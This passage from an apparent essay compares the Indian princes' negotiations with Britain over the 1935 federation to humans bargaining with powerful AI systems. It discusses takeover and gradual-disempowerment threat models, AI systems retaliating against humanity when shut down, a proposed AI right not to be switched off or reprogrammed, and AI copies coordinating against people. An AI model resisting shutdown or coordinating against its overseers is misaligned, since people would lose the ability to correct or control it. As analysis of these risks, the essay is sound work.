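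Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, is less hopeful. He argues that an AI system whose power is growing would face the commitment problem Powell described, so people might attack it while they could still win. He limits the argument to AI systems of roughly human power. Theories of bargaining would apply no more to much stronger systems than they do to people who step on ant-hills.

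*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without a war. Governments and markets serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. In the United States, for example, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century. If AI replaces people in these roles, governments and companies will have less reason to look after them, and competition will push each government and company to adopt AI in their place. People might still vote and "nominally maintain sovereignty" while AI systems did most of the governing.

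*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. A long pause would give people time to protect their position. Still, the account by Kulveit and colleagues fits the princes' later history better than a model of war does. The princes kept their thrones and salutes while the British extended paramountcy, and they lost most of their remaining leverage in 1947 because the British no longer needed them.

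### Unequal members

People facing a powerful AI system would probably divide over what they feared most, as Bikaner and Hyderabad did at Simla in 1932. The owner of a power station would have something to sell the system, but a worker it had replaced might not. A group with human enemies might want the system's protection more than it wanted limits on the system.

Salib and Goldstein identify another inequality. A company that shuts down a disobedient AI system gains by replacing it with a more useful one. But the system might retaliate against everyone it expected to take the company's side, which could mean all of humanity. The company could therefore start a conflict while suffering only a small part of the harm.

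The princes' power to block the federation would be harder to reproduce, because it came from the accession threshold in the 1935 Act. A human coalition would have no such rule, and would have more power the harder it was for the AI system to replace what the coalition withheld. If the system needed electricity from six of ten suppliers, any five could stop it by refusing to sell. If it needed only three, eight would have to refuse, and any one of those eight could end the boycott by selling again.

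### Separate bargains

Salib and Goldstein want people and AI systems to make billions of separate bargains that each benefit both parties. The growth of paramountcy is a reason for caution, because officials often applied terms agreed with one state to others that had not consented. A bargain with an AI system could also harm people who had no part in it, for example if the system used the computing time it earned to become strong enough to stop trading.

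Salib and Goldstein propose attaching duties to the rights. The law would stop recognising a system's contracts and property if it used its wealth to increase its ability to harm people. They also think that giving AI systems rights to privacy, or to copy or improve themselves, would make people less safe. People would have to enforce these restrictions together, even when a breach profited some of them. The Chamber had no comparable rule to stop a ruler from accepting a concession that weakened the others.

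An AI system could deal separately with far more people than Linlithgow's three emissaries could. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI systems can be copied for the cost of the computing power, and they expect people to rely on them increasingly for news and analysis. Someone deciding whether to join a coalition might then have to ask an AI system how many others were joining. In the example of the ten rulers, beliefs about how many others would join could decide whether the federation began.

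The emissaries visited the rulers separately, but the rulers still met in Bombay and refused together. A human coalition might likewise withstand private bargaining if its members had their own reliable way of communicating. But it would lack the protection the accession threshold gave the rulers, because an AI system might benefit from every person it won over.

### Guarantees from the stronger side

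The princes' treaties resembled what Salib and Goldstein call basic negative rights, which protect their holder from the worst treatment. Salib and Goldstein discuss a right for AI systems not to be switched off or reprogrammed. They argue that such a right benefits one side at the other's expense, so the stronger side will be tempted to withdraw it. The same argument would apply to people who wanted protection from a stronger AI system.

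Their model also shows how easily such a right can fail. With the payoffs above, people could get 5,000 by exploiting the AI systems and give up 1,500 of it to treat them better. The AI systems would then get 1,500 for obeying and only 1,000 for fighting back, while people would keep 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the systems alone. But if exploiting the systems were worth only 3,999, people would still have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile. That would leave them with less than 2,999, so they would do better to leave the systems alone, and the agreement would fail.

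The British kept their promises to the princes most reliably when they benefited from doing so. They protected the princes as a counterweight to Congress, and stopped when they left India. This supports Salib and Goldstein's view that promises are more credible when both sides gain, but the princes could not make the British go on needing them. People might have the same difficulty with an AI system that had learned to maintain its own servers.

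People could rely less on promises if they kept a way to enforce them. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) responds to the fear that AI rights would outlaw the switch people might need to shut down a dangerous system. It argues that a shutdown procedure would be at least as safe and feasible if AI systems had rights as if the law treated them as objects. Goldstein expects such a switch to be very hard to negotiate, because accepting one would weaken the system in every later dispute.

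The princes faced this difficulty as the weaker party, since they could ask for a court but could not make the British obey it. People who could still switch off a powerful AI system would be in a better position than people who had to ask it to accept an off-switch.

One clear advantage of the small trades that Salib and Goldstein propose is that someone who regretted a contract with an AI system could decline the next one, whereas a ruler who joined the federation of 1935 could never leave. But paramountcy had also grown by small steps, and the freedom to refuse is worth little once the alternatives are gone. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon replace. A country that had stopped training engineers could still refuse an AI system's terms, but it would have few people to do the work instead.

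### Members without support at home

British protection let rulers govern for years without much popular support, so many had little to rely on when agitation spread in 1938. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar effect in states that depend on oil revenue, where governments have less reason to listen to citizens because they do not need to tax them heavily.

They expect revenue from AI to have the same effect. AI police and soldiers would make matters worse, because human ones can refuse orders and a government must avoid antagonising them too much. A government that depended on AI for its money and security might claim to represent its people in a human coalition, but it would find it hard to oppose the system that kept it in power.

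However, weak leaders would not always give in. Goldstein warns that politicians might start a conflict with AI systems to distract people from problems at home, and notes that some scholars explain Argentina's part in the 1982 Falklands war in this way. A coalition of unpopular governments might therefore be too aggressive as easily as too compliant.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Some of the restraints on the British, such as the government's promise to Parliament not to press the princes, had little to do with the princes' own strength. An AI system that held power itself might not answer to any parliament. As long as a company still owned the system and obeyed the courts, people could use the law to restrain the system through the company.

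The British also wanted the princes as allies, for political reasons that an AI system might not share. It would probably need people for economic reasons, and that need could end if it found a cheaper way to do their work. But a system whose makers had taught it to value people for their own sake might protect them even when they had nothing to offer.

The balance of power would also shift differently. The princes had reason to fear that Britain would become too weak to keep its promises, whereas Goldstein fears that AI systems will grow so powerful that they no longer need to keep theirs. He expects their abilities to grow with computing power and data, sometimes in sudden jumps, and thinks AI systems may speed up this growth by improving one another.

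In both cases the weaker side loses by waiting. The princes had the most influence while Parliament was still considering the reforms, and people would have the most influence before AI systems became much stronger. But people could not rely much on a promise from a system that was about to become stronger. They might do better to use their early influence to slow the change, and Goldstein suggests limiting how fast AI capabilities grow. He cites Fearon's finding that rational parties may still be able to avoid war by bargaining if power shifts gradually.

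Congress could correspond to a new version of the AI system or to a rival system. The princes worried that a future Indian government would not honour British promises, and people might worry that a new version would not honour its predecessor's. Rival systems might also compete for human support, as Congress and the British sometimes competed for influence over the states.

Goldstein allows that the AI side could be a single system, many copies of one system, or a group of different systems acting under an agreement. He suggests building AI systems to varied designs to make it harder for them to act together. People would then be using divide and rule themselves. This might fail if the systems were better at co-operating than the people trying to divide them. Salib and Goldstein also warn that AI systems able to co-ordinate easily with many copies of themselves could have less reason to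 keep the peace.

An AI system might also be better than the British at making believable promises. Nobody could examine a Viceroy's intentions or ensure that the next one would share them. If developers could build a system to keep its commitments, and the people who relied on it could check the design, those people would avoid much of the problem the princes had with guarantees. This is not yet possible. Salib and Goldstein write that nobody knows how to reliably ensure that AI systems pursue the goals people want, and Goldstein adds that the systems' training gives people little insight into how they will pursue those goals.

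Finally, the AI system might not be an adversary. Salib and Goldstein assume that its goals conflict with people's, and if those goals did not conflict, people would have much less need of a coalition. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if every system did what its designers intended, companies and governments would still compete by replacing people with AI, which could leave most people without influence.

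### How much one case can show

The strongest lesson is that the power to refuse protects a weaker side only to the extent that the stronger side needs its agreement. This does not depend on the British being human or the princes being autocrats, and Salib and Goldstein, as well as Kulveit and colleagues, reach similar conclusions about AI through different arguments. The princes also had no guarantees they could enforce without British help, which gives people good reason to want such guarantees with a dominant AI system.

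The lessons about unity are less certain. A common demand did not get the princes better terms in 1939, and historians still disagree about why the federation failed. If Ashton is right about delay, the failure reflects the stronger side's mistakes more than the weaker side's divisions. The federation also never began, so no one can know whether its court would have protected the states that joined.

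Other cases could suggest different conclusions. Kulveit and colleagues compare the future of human culture with that of Indigenous peoples in North America, who now have better tools for making and sharing their art but remain marginal in the countries where they live. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had a history of trading with each other. That research compares many cities, so it is better evidence about the effects of trade than a single failed negotiation. A similar study of weaker groups bargaining with much stronger powers would need to include groups that obtained good terms and check whether those terms lasted.
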